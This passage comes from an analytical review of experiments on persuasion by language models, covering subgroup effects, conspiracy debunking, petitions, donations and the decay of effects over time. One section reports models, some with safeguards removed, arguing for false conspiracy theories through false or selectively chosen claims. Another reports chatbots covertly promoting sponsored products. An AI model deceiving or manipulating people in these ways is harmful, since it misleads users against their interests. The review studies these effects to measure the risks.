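Hackenburg and colleagues also used machine learning to find the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, personalization and training. They chose them using one part of the data and measured their effects on another, so that lucky results would not inflate the estimate. These combinations shifted opinion by 15.9 points across all participants and by 26.5 among initial opponents. A writer could therefore report either 9.4 or 26.5 points from the same dataset, depending on which conversations and people are counted.

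Opponents may move further because they have more room on the scale, or because supporters have already heard the AI's arguments. An ordinary rating scale can't separate these explanations, since a supporter whose conviction deepens may already be at the top of the scale. *Confronting core issues* addresses this problem by introducing two measures that are less likely to hit a ceiling, one of attitude defense and one of extremity. Its experiments were tailored to individual participants, some of whom already gave the highest possible answers about the strength and certainty of their attitudes.

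The AI's lead over humans was also smaller among people who already agreed more. In the experiments with debaters, the lead was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of prior agreement and 3.7 for people at the 75th. The lead would also shrink if both effects fell in proportion, so this doesn't show that humans are relatively better at persuading supporters. For example, if the AI moved sceptics by 18 points and supporters by 8, and humans moved them by 9 and 4, the lead would fall from 9 points to 4 although the AI was twice as persuasive as humans in both groups.

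Knowledge of the issue made a smaller difference, with a lead of 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among people who knew more. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 14 characteristics of participants, and only prior agreement and knowledge reliably changed the lead after correction for the number of tests. The result for knowledge makes sense if the AI persuades mainly by supplying facts, because people who know more have less to learn from it.

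### Correcting for a different mix of opinions

Suppose two research teams test the same model. In both studies, a conversation with it moves opponents by 15 points, undecided people by 9 and supporters by 3. Team A asks about an unpopular policy and team B about a popular one, so team A starts with more opponents and fewer supporters.

| Prior opinion | Effect (points) | Share in study A | Share in study B | Common mix |
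|---|---|---|---|---|
| opponents | 15 | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| undecided | 9 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| supporters | 3 | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| **average effect** | | **11.4** | **6.6** | **9.0** |

The average treatment effect is the sum of the group effects $\tau_g$, each multiplied by the group's share $p_g$ of the sample:

$$\text{ATE} = \sum_g p_g\,\tau_g$$

The average effect is $0.6 \times 15 + 0.2 \times 9 + 0.2 \times 3 = 11.4$ in study A and 6.6 in study B. Someone who saw only these averages would think the model was about 70% more persuasive on study A's policy, although people with the same prior opinion responded identically in both studies.

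Both teams can remove the gap by reweighting their participants to the common mix in the last column. Each person's weight is their group's share in the common mix divided by its share in the study. In study A, an opponent counts for 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67 of a person, and a supporter for 0.40/0.20, or 2. In study B these two weights are swapped, and after reweighting both studies have an average of 9.0.

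The teams have to measure each group's effect against control participants with the same prior opinion, so that regression to the mean cancels out. Reweighting leaves the random assignment intact, because participants gave their first rating before they were assigned. It reduces precision, because a few people count double. If ratings are equally spread out in every group, 1,000 reweighted participants in either study give about as much precision as 790 unweighted ones.

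In real studies, a gap will often remain after reweighting, because the topics differ in other ways or because people differ within each of the three broad groups. For example, an opponent at 5 and an opponent at 45 are not equally easy to persuade. Reweighting also can't account for a group that a study never recruited, so a study of committed believers can't show how undecided people would respond.

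### Strongly held opinions

A rating of agreement doesn't always show how strongly a person holds an opinion. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues examined strength of opinion in an experiment published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, and they corrected part of the analysis in a 2026 *Author Correction*. Dolan (2025) describes the design in *Scientists demonstrate that "AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality"*. In online debates against another person or GPT-4, 900 people argued a randomly assigned side, whatever they believed. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics, and others received no personal information. The researchers sorted the topics into three tiers by whether opinions on them were weak, medium or strong. Combining these conditions gives 12 groups, with about 75 people in each if the groups were equal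 in size.

When GPT-4 had personal information about a participant, the odds that the participant moved towards its side were 81% higher than in debates between two humans without such information. This advantage was largest on topics where opinions were weak, and was smaller and not statistically significant where they were strong.

The correction concerns a different comparison, but it shows how imprecise the experiment was. Salvi and colleagues had reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal information than without it. After they fixed a calculation error, the increase in odds was 48.7%, with a 95% interval from −2.9% to 127.6%, so it is unclear from the data whether the information helped.

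That interval uses data from all three tiers of topics. A single tier has about a third of the participants, so its interval is about $\sqrt{3}$ times as wide on a logarithmic scale. Suppose GPT-4's true advantage over humans was 81% in every tier, and the experiment estimated it about as precisely as the comparison in the correction. A typical interval for one tier would then run from about −13% to 280%, and about two in three such tests would not reach statistical significance. The result for strongly held opinions is therefore compatible with no difference between the tiers, and is only suggestive evidence that firmly held opinions are harder for an AI to change.

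### Conspiracy beliefs

Research on conspiracy theories provides evidence that firm opinions do not generally resist persuasion. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested whether earlier attempts to correct such beliefs had failed because the counterevidence was too weak and too general. Some participants discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4 Turbo, which offered evidence against their own version of it, while the control group talked with an AI about something unrelated. Discussing the conspiracy theory reduced belief in it by about 20%, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and the effect was still there two months later.

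The analysis contained errors, and *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the paper and its analysis code applied the criteria for screening participants inconsistently, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data. The screened samples now contain 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second. Of these people, 2,044 in total entered the primary analyses, and the reduction is still about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments. Those experiments are more reassuring than the corrected analysis because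 they don't rely on the original data.

The 20% is a share of the initial belief, so someone who starts at 80 falls 16 scale points and someone who starts at 55 falls 11. A debunking conversation can therefore look more effective in points in a study of committed believers than in a study of doubters, even if it removes the same share of belief from both.

This could also explain a result that seems to contradict the debates with GPT-4. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. Talking with an AI that fact-checked those claims reduced participants' confidence in them, compared with an unrelated chat and with a simple statement that the claim was wrong. Confidence fell most among those who had believed the claims most strongly. If everyone gave up a fifth of their belief,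 a person at 95 would lose 19 points and a person at 60 would lose 12.

The size of the effect may also depend on whether the question is about facts or values. One of the debates with GPT-4 was about whether students should have to wear school uniforms, which depends partly on what people want from a school. Whether election fraud happened is a factual question, and an AI can answer a specific claim about it with specific evidence. *Just the Facts* found a much weaker effect when the AI couldn't use evidence and reasoned counterarguments. That result fits this explanation, but the experiment covered only conspiracy beliefs, so it didn't compare factual questions with questions of value.

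### Arguing for something false

The AI in these debunking experiments mostly argued for the truth, which might be why it succeeded. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. Unsure participants could move about as far in either direction, and using them on both sides avoided comparing believers with sceptics. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

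| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
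| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

With safeguards removed, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. The difference of 1.5 points (95% interval −0.95 to 4.01) was not statistically significant. But debunking produced large shifts more often, with 16% of participants moving by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

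These figures are changes from before to after a conversation, because Costello and colleagues included no control group. They justify this with earlier studies in which people who chatted about an unrelated topic hardly changed their belief. Random assignment still gives solid evidence of the gap between the two groups, which was 25.7 points in the first experiment, but a control group would be needed to determine how much of it came from promoting and how much from debunking. If belief would have risen by 2 points anyway, the true effects would be 11.6 points for promoting and 14.1 for debunking, so debunking would have the larger effect.

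The instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief by about 60%, from 11.9 points to 4.6, and left debunking about as effective as before. In 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. It must have risen by nearly 8 points in the other 85% to produce the overall average. A little more than half of the reduction therefore came from weaker persuasion when the model complied, and the rest came from its failure to comply. GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without any such instruction. It complied in only 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average.

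But a model can defend a false conclusion without making many false claims, by picking out suspicious facts and leaving out the context that explains them. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, GPT-4o still raised belief by 10.7 points without safeguards and by 11.5 in its standard form. A larger share of false claims didn't clearly make models more persuasive either. Gemini 3 Pro raised belief less than Claude Opus 4.6 even though its share of false claims was more than twice as large, but the two models differ in many other ways.

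Political topics show a similar pattern. In one condition of *Levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, and its persuasive effect didn't significantly change. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. In the experiments with debaters, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Participants also had little idea when a persuader was making things up, as their sense that their partner had lied hardly correlated with the share of inaccurate claims ($r = 0.05$).

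Being less familiar may even make false arguments more persuasive. Participants in the first conspiracy experiment rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, how much the AI had told them that was new to them. The average was 6.2 when the AI argued for the conspiracy theory and 5.1 when it argued against it.

The effect also varied by conspiracy theory. Costello and colleagues found a difference of 38.7 points between the two groups for the theory that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job, and 18.3 points for a cover-up at Area 51, a US military base. Participants chose their own theories, so the same model could have a different average effect on a sample of people who chose different ones.

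## The outcome: opinions, intentions and actions

Most experiments on persuasion by language models end with people rating how much they agree with a statement. Others record how convincing people found the message, what they intend to do, how they answer a quiz for money, whether they sign a petition, or how much they give to charity. The same conversation can have a large effect on one of these outcomes and a small effect on another.

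### Ratings of the message

Perceived message effectiveness is the outcome furthest from behaviour. Participants read a message and rate how convincing it seems, so researchers don't need a control group or an initial rating of opinion. Noels and colleagues describe several health studies that used it, including one in which people rated vaccine appeals by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, above official ones. They also warn that a reader can find a message very persuasive and still not change their mind. Someone who already has the vaccine may rate an appeal highly without changing their opinion or behaviour.

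*The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness* (2007), a meta-analysis of 40 results, found a correlation of 0.41 between ratings of perceived effectiveness and attitudes. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on language models, describes the link as relatively weak. Even a strong correlation would not justify ranking messages by their ratings, because it compares people rather than messages. Even if the people who rate a message highly tend to be the ones it moves most, message A could have an average rating of 70 and move opinion by 5 points, while message B has an average rating of 60 and moves it by 8.

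Ratings and opinions can also respond differently to the same change in an experiment. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people each hold four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo through a virtual-reality headset. In two of them, the headset passed the participant's heart rate and pupil size to the model. Before participants knew this, they rated the model 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. After they found out, the difference shrank to 0.33 points. Their opinions also moved more when the model had the data, and that difference did not shrink significantly after disclosure. Someone looking only at the ratings would conclude that disclosure had removed most of the effect. The study is too small to be conclusive, and disclosure always came halfway through, so fatigue or boredom could explain the lower ratings.

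### Agreement and intentions

Agreement ratings measure the opinion itself, but participants may give the answer they think the researchers want. Using a control group that has a neutral chat doesn't correct for this, because people who have just discussed an unrelated topic such as recycling have no reason to think anyone wants them to support a policy.

Two findings suggest that such politeness is not the main source of the effects. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 people talked with a chatbot that spoke for a policy campaign, and those who learned that it intended to persuade them changed their answers less. If participants were just complying with the chatbot's visible aim, they should have changed their answers more when that aim was plainer. But a person can resist a campaign and still want to please a researcher. In their work on expert persuaders, Hackenburg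 and colleagues found that some of the AI's effect remained months later, when people had little reason to repeat a polite answer. Most of the effect had faded by then, though, and this argument applies only to the part that lasted.

Researchers can also ask people what they intend to do. Intentions are closer to behaviour than opinions are, but stating one takes no effort, so they can overstate how many people will act. Researchers may still be able to use intentions to rank messages correctly if they overstate every message's effect by a similar amount. On this basis, *Message Generalizations That Support Evidence-Based Persuasive Message Design* concludes that campaigners choosing between messages need not collect data on behaviour.

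### Quiz answers

Liu and colleagues ran a paid quiz in which answering out of politeness could cost participants money. The questions covered trivia, illusions and forecasts. The results differed between truthful persuasion, towards the right answer, and deceptive persuasion, towards the wrong one. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right.

| Persuader | Argued for | Chose the persuader's answer | Answered correctly | Change from quiz takers alone (points) |
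|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | right answer | 88.6% | 82.4% | +12.2 |
| Paid human | right answer | 85.1% | 78.0% | +7.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | wrong answer | 45.7% | 55.1% | −15.1 |
| Paid human | wrong answer | 35.4% | 62.4% | −7.8 |

When the persuader argues for the right answer, following the persuader means answering correctly, so the two rates should match. However, the paper reports that participants followed the persuader 88.6% of the time and answered correctly 82.4% of the time. The effect of truthful persuasion by Claude could therefore be 18 points or 12, depending on the measure. For deceptive persuasion, the two measures nearly agree.

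Claude's deceptive effect looks larger than its truthful one, but deception had more answers it could change, since 70% of the unaided answers were right and only 30% were wrong. Going by accuracy, Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong and misled people on about 22% of those that would have been right.

The result also depended on the number of questions. On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a human. This lead shrank to about 4 points by the tenth question, because Claude's persuasiveness fell by about 1 point per question while the humans' stayed level. A one-question quiz would therefore have produced a much larger estimate than the 7.6-point average. The fall came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Participants who stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer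 while Claude argued against it followed Claude less afterwards (60.5% of the time, against 72.6%). The same experience with a human made no significant difference. These participants may have known more to begin with, but that should have made them resist humans as well.

In a follow-up with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, truthful persuasion raised accuracy by 8.3 points and deceptive persuasion lowered it by 17.5 points. Liu and colleagues also compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment, using only the question types covered in both experiments. DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive than the humans when arguing for wrong answers (34.7% versus 28.2%), but not when arguing for right ones. This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because participants were not randomly assigned between the two experiments.

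Payment makes the quiz a good test of what people believe to be true. It is a poorer guide to political opinion, because an unsure quiz taker can follow a confident partner without giving up anything they care about.

### Signing a petition

To test whether AI conversations lead people to act, Hackenburg and colleagues ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part more than once. Each experiment used eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, electoral reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. A model tried to persuade participants to sign one of them but did not reveal this aim. The control group chatted with an AI about neutral subjects such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. Conversations lasted about five turns and seven minutes.

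Everyone was then free to sign the petition. Those who said they wanted to could go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and click to sign. Only people who completed every step counted as having signed, so the measure excludes those who said they wanted to sign but did not finish.

In the first experiment, in September 2025, the persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points. They also affected three other actions:

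- People were 11.3 points more likely to leave money they had raised with the petition's organisation when they could switch it to another charity.
- They donated 4.9 points more of their bonus.
- They made 2.3 more clicks, out of a possible 100, in a tedious task that earned money for the organisation. This effect lost statistical significance when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty.

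The second experiment, in March 2026, tested eight strategies and raised signing by 19.7 points. One of the eight, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, had also been used in the first experiment. Its effect on signing rose from about 12 points to 16.2, so the new strategies can explain only part of the increase. The newer models, the two new petitions or the different sample could explain the rest.

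The information strategy was among the best at raising support for a petition and the worst at getting people to sign it. A combined strategy, which let the model choose among all the others, raised signing by 23.7 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2, and leading them through increasingly specific commitments raised it by 20.6.

In the first experiment, instructions to use information about the issue affected support nearly three times as much as other instructions did (0.20 against 0.07 standardized units), but affected signing almost equally (12 points against 13). Both experiments therefore show that information, which works by packing a conversation with factual claims, loses its advantage when the outcome is a signature, though only the second suggests that it is worse than the alternatives.

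Signing also has weaknesses as a measure. It takes only about a minute, and the opportunity came straight after a conversation that participants were paid to have. Some may also have signed because they thought the researchers hoped they would. Signing takes more effort than giving a rating, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

### Do the same conversations change opinions and actions?

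The first experiment had 15 persuasive conditions, which combined five models with three types of instruction. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across these conditions and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that comparisons based on opinion may generalise poorly to behaviour.

Correlations over so few conditions are very imprecise. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval runs from −0.47 to 0.55 for the 15 conditions and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the eight strategies. Pooling the two correlations gives 0.09, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.51. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the 15 conditions combine five models with three types of instruction and so carry less information than 15 unrelated conditions would.

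Noise in the estimates also pulls a correlation towards zero. If the true effects on opinion and signing correlate at $\rho$, the correlation between the estimated effects will be roughly

$$r \approx \rho\sqrt{R_{\text{opinion}} \, R_{\text{signing}}}, \qquad R = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true effects across conditions, and $s$ is the standard error of each estimate. $R$ is the share of the variation between estimates that comes from differences in the true effects. If every strategy raised signing by nearly the same amount, $R_{\text{signing}}$ and the observed correlation would both be close to zero, even if opinion and action were closely linked.

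The effects on signing fell in a narrow range, from 16.2 to 23.7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues' test for differences between the eight strategies gave a statistic of 22.42, where chance alone would produce about 7. This implies that about 69% of the variation in the estimates came from real differences between the strategies, and that the true effects had a standard deviation of around 2 points.

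For the first experiment, we have to assume a signing rate. If 30% of the roughly 430 people in each condition signed, the standard error of each condition's rate was about 2.2 points. A true standard deviation of 2 points across conditions would then account for only 45% of the variance in the observed rates.

The opinion estimates were probably more reliable. They correlated with how much participants said they had learned (0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second), which would be unlikely if the estimates were mostly noise. In the table, 80% of their variation is assumed to be real.

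| True correlation | Chance of 0.05 or less over 15 conditions | Chance of 0.18 or less over 8 strategies | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5% | 13% | under 1% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 32% | 6% |
| 0 | 57% | 66% | 37% |

Together, the two results are therefore good evidence against a strong correlation and weak evidence against a moderate one. These conclusions depend on the assumed spread of true effects. If the true effects on signing in the first experiment had a standard deviation of only 1 point, a true correlation of 0.8 would produce an observed correlation of 0.05 or less about 19% of the time.

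A separate analysis by Hackenburg and colleagues strengthens the case because it doesn't rely on differences between a handful of conditions. They split participants by whether they already supported the petition. Opinions changed mostly among non-supporters, but the increase in signing came mostly from supporters. If conversations produced signatures mainly by changing minds, signing should have risen most among the people whose opinions changed most. The analysis was exploratory. Supporters also had less room to move on the rating scale, but the researchers report that this doesn't explain the pattern.

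The split also suggests why the correlation could be low. Facts may move an opponent from 2 to 4 on a seven-point scale, which raises average support but leaves that person unwilling to sign. A supporter at 6 may need only a reminder or a plan to sign. Opinion change could still matter for action if several conversations eventually turned the opponent into a supporter, but an experiment that counts signatures only minutes after one conversation would miss this effect.

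Substantial older evidence points the other way. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) compared effects within 317 studies of 22 kinds of message variation, and found the relative effectiveness of messages "strikingly similar" across attitudes, intentions and behaviour. That is far more evidence than 23 conditions on ten petitions provide. The two findings are compatible if the older studies mostly varied how a message made its case, while some of the petition strategies helped people go from agreeing to acting. A plan for when to sign gives nobody a new reason to support the cause, so a measure of opinion would probably understate its effect on signing.

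### Money

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured persuasion through a spending decision. In the study, 2,012 frequent readers chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. Among people who used a search engine that ranked sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them.

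Participants could then keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book in every condition, with no significant differences. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence of real conviction, because people whom the chatbot had talked into a choice they didn't care about should have taken the dollar more often than people who had used the search engine. However, over 60% of people preferred a dollar to the book they had picked, so the chatbot was influencing a choice that most of them didn't care much about. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 points in the groups that had faced a persuasive chatbot.

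The strongest evidence on charitable giving comes from the Save the Children experiment in Hackenburg and colleagues' work on expert persuaders. The persuaders were Claude Opus 4.6 and canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the £1 bonus, or about 21 pence per person (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0). The canvassers raised them by 6.6 points (1.5 to 11.6). The paper describes the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect is so uncertain. With the gap between them held at 14.7 points, the ratio ranges from about 2 to 11 across the canvassers' interval. The estimate of the gap is much more precise, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 points.

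The 21.3-point effect is also more than four times the 4.9-point effect on donations in the first petition experiment. The models in that experiment asked for a signature, and the increase in donations was a side effect, whereas Claude asked for the donation itself and was instructed to explain what individual gifts achieve. An AI evidently changes an action more when it is trying to change that action.

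Donations can also be a misleading measure. People may give more readily from a bonus they received minutes earlier than from their own savings, and a gift of 21 pence is a much smaller commitment than a monthly direct debit. When the researchers offered a new bonus months later, they detected no effect on giving.

### What a ranking by opinion change says about action

AI out-persuaded the canvassers on both opinions and donations, which is some evidence that large differences between persuaders carry over from opinions to actions. But the researchers changed the AI's instructions between the two tests, replacing information about the issue with information about what donations achieve. In the donation test, they compared AI with humans when both were trying to raise money. They didn't test whether the system that was best at changing opinions was also best at raising money.

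Differences between AI models in their effect on opinion are harder to carry over to actions. Suppose the true correlation between models' effects on opinion and on signing is 0.5, and their effects on signing have a standard deviation of 2 points, as the strategies' effects did. A model one standard deviation above average on opinion would then be expected to increase signing by only 1 point more than the average model. The average persuasive conversation increased signing by 13 to 20 points. Choosing the model ranked highest on opinion would therefore matter much less than having a persuasive conversation at all, and changing the instructions could easily reverse the order of two models.

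A large effect on opinion is therefore a reasonable warning that a model could also get people to act, at least when the action is as easy as signing a petition. It doesn't show which of two persuasive models would get more signatures, and it is even less informative about higher-stakes decisions such as whether to get vaccinated, which none of these experiments measured. A model that barely changes opinions may still be harmful. Some of the strategies in the second petition experiment had no significant effect on support, yet all eight raised signing by at least 16 points.

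## The delay between conversation and measurement

Nearly all the effects described so far come from ratings, choices or gifts that participants made within minutes of a conversation. A voter who talks with a chatbot in September may not vote until November, so some researchers have asked their participants the same questions again weeks or months later. In one follow-up, the whole effect remained after two weeks, and in another, about a seventh of the effect remained after most of a year.

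### The retention ratio

Let $E_0$ be the effect right after the conversation and $E_t$ the effect among the same people at a follow-up. The retention ratio is the share that remains:

$$R_t = \frac{E_t}{E_0} = \frac{\bar{Y}_{T,t} - \bar{Y}_{C,t}}{\bar{Y}_{T,0} - \bar{Y}_{C,0}}$$

Here $\bar{Y}_T$ and $\bar{Y}_C$ are the average ratings of the treatment and control groups. Because both effects are differences from a control group, the retention ratio can fall even if nobody in the treatment group changes back. Suppose the treatment group averages 60 after the conversation and the control group 50. If news coverage then raises the control group to 56 while the treatment group stays at 60, the effect drops from 10 points to 4 and the ratio is 0.4, because 6 of the 10 points would have come without the conversation.

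The immediate and follow-up effects must come from the same people, because those who answer a second survey may have responded differently to the conversation from those who don't. Suppose the conversation moves half the participants by 12 points and the other half by 4, for an average of 8, and these changes last. If only the second half return, the follow-up effect is 4 points. Dividing this by 8 gives a ratio of 0.5, which wrongly suggests that half the effect has faded. Dividing it by 4, the immediate effect among those who returned, gives the correct ratio of 1.

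Chen and colleagues reported an immediate effect of 0.363 points for nearly all of their 5,198 participants and a later effect of 0.206 for the 3,412 who came back. Dividing the later effect by the immediate one gives 57%, but the returners kept 57% of their effect only if their immediate effect was also 0.363. If it was 0.32, they kept 64%, and if it was 0.41, they kept 50%. In *Levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by using only people who had answered both surveys.

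The ratio is also unstable when the first effect is small, because any error in the later effect is divided by $E_0$. Hackenburg and colleagues re-surveyed people from their experiments with expert persuaders and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). Both intervals are about 3 points wide, but as a share of the first effect, the human interval (−15% to 26%) is nearly twice as wide as the AI's (3% to 26%). If the first effect were 1 point, a 3-point interval would span 300 percentage points of retention, which is too wide for the ratio to be useful.

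### People who do not come back

Few participants leave during a session, but many ignore an invitation that arrives weeks later. Chen and colleagues lost about a third of their participants after five weeks, and Hackenburg and colleagues lost about three in ten in their experiments on attitudes after five to ten months. Losses can be much heavier when a study has several sessions. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) invited Italian adults to four weekly conversations with a language model. Of the 2,644 who registered, 814 finished and 770 passed the quality checks. That study had no group without persuasive conversations, so it can't measure decay.

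If people drop out of every group at the same rate and for the same reasons, the retention ratio is still right for those who return, though it may not hold for the rest. Drop-out rates that differ between groups are more serious because they can bias the follow-up effect itself. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 32.1% of those who watched the unrelated video were missing at follow-up, compared with 34.7% of those who talked with the chatbot and 36.0% of those who watched the teacher's persuasive video.

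A worst-case calculation shows how much the gap of 2.6 percentage points could matter. Suppose the chatbot put off some people who would have returned after the unrelated video. Then 3.8% of the returners in the unrelated-video group have no counterparts in the chatbot group. Assume also that the average answer about college tuition at follow-up was 2.6 on the five-point scale, around what it was before the experiment. Removing that 3.8% would cut the chatbot's effect from 0.206 to 0.14 if they had all given the lowest answer, and raise it to 0.30 if they had all given the highest. Drop-out of this kind therefore can't account for the whole of the later effect, but it widens the retention figure from 57% to a range of 39% to 83%. The true figure is probably much closer to the middle of that range, since the returners in all the groups had held similar views at the start.

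Return rates in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up didn't differ between people who had talked with an AI and those who had talked with a human. The AI's lead also held when the researchers reweighted the people who returned and calculated bounds for unequal drop-out. These checks are useful because the follow-up was not preregistered.

### What the follow-ups found

*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) reports the follow-up that found no loss after two weeks. For about 12 minutes, GPT-4.1 questioned participants about the limits of their knowledge and their openness to other views, while a control group chatted about subjects such as cats and dogs. Participants then rated how readily they doubt and revise their own opinions.

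| Study | Persuader | Sample | Delay | Effect at first and later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahjabin and Baten | GPT-4.1 | 400 US adults; 346 answered every survey | 14 days | 0.187 and 0.187 points (1–7) | 102% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, *Levers* | GPT-4o | part of a study of 29,560 UK adults, begun in December 2024 | 1 month | share only | 36% and 42% |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5,198 people in December 2024; 3,412 in January 2025 | 5 weeks | 0.363 and 0.206 points (1–5) | about 57% |
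| Costello and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 748 people in the first study, after correction | 2 months | belief about 20% lower; effect remained | no separate figure |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, attitudes | several frontier models | 2,782 people in September 2026, including those who talked with humans | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 and 1.9 points (0–100) | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, attitudes | human persuaders | same survey | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 and 0.4 points (0–100) | 5% |
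| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Claude Opus 4.6, compared with canvassers | 2,888 people before drop-out | about 4.5 months | lead of 14.7 and 1.4 points of a £1 bonus | later lead not detectable |

The 36% for *Levers* comes from a GPT-4o conversation about the ten stances with moderate public support, and the 42% comes from another about the larger set of 697. Chen and colleagues' 57% is higher, but a rough 95% interval around it, ignoring drop-out, runs from 38% to 76%, so the gap between the two studies could be mostly chance.

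In Chen and colleagues' study, retention also depended on how the outcome was measured. With their three policy questions recoded as yes or no, the chatbot's average effect fell from 12.4 percentage points to 5.3 by the later measurement, so 43% of it remained. Someone who moves from 2 to 4 on the five-point scale and later slips to 3 has kept half of the movement but no longer counts as a supporter. If the conversation moves many people only just past the cut-off, the share of supporters will decay faster than the average rating.

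Mahjabin and Baten found no detectable decay, but their study was too small to rule out substantial decay. The 95% interval for the change between the two effects runs from a fall of 0.091 points to a rise of 0.092, so retention could be anywhere from about 51% to 149%. An effect that loses 60% a month at a constant rate would still have 63% left after half a month, which is well inside that range, so their result is compatible with the decay in *Levers*. The standardized effect did fall, from a Hedges' $g$ of 0.46 to 0.41, because individual changes varied more at the follow-up. Calculating retention from $g$ would therefore give a ratio of 0.89 instead of 1.02.

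The conspiracy experiment is harder to reconcile with *Levers*. Costello and colleagues followed up participants in the first of their two studies after 10 days and after two months, and the effect remained. If belief had recovered at the rate in *Levers*, a 20% reduction would have shrunk to about 3% after two months. Perhaps people who learn that a particular claim is false have little reason to believe it again, whereas they keep hearing arguments about public policy from both sides. The studies differ in too many other ways for us to test that explanation by comparing them.

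At follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a new £1 bonus and asked how much of it they wanted to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations. The interval for the AI's lead runs from −2.2 to 5.0 points, so up to a third of the original 14.7-point lead could have remained. If the effect on giving had lasted as well as the effect on attitudes, the lead would have been about 2 points, too small for this follow-up to distinguish from zero.

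### Does the decay slow down?

The simplest model of decay is a constant monthly loss, like that of a radioactive substance. If a share $k$ of the effect survives each month, the retention ratio after $t$ months is

$$R_t = k^t$$

*Levers* suggests a $k$ of about 0.4. After ten months, the share left would be $0.4^{10}$, or about 0.01%, and the AI's 12.9 points would have shrunk to a thousandth of a point. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 1.9 points, or 14%, remained. Some of their participants had talked with the AI only five months earlier, but even if all of them had, a $k$ of 0.4 would leave 1%, or 0.13 points, which is below the lower end of the interval around 1.9.

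One explanation is that decay slows down. Some people may forget the conversation within weeks while others make the new opinion their own, so the average falls quickly at first and then levels off. For example, if 14% of the effect never fades and the rest shrinks by 70% a month, about 40% is left after one month and 14% after ten:

$$R_t = 0.14 + 0.86 \times 0.30^t$$

The other explanation is that the effects in the two projects decay at different rates. The conversations with the newer models were longer than those in *Levers* and always used the information-heavy strategy. The issues and the baseline also differed. If the newer conversations changed opinions more durably, a constant loss of 18% a month would explain the 14% without the decay slowing over time.

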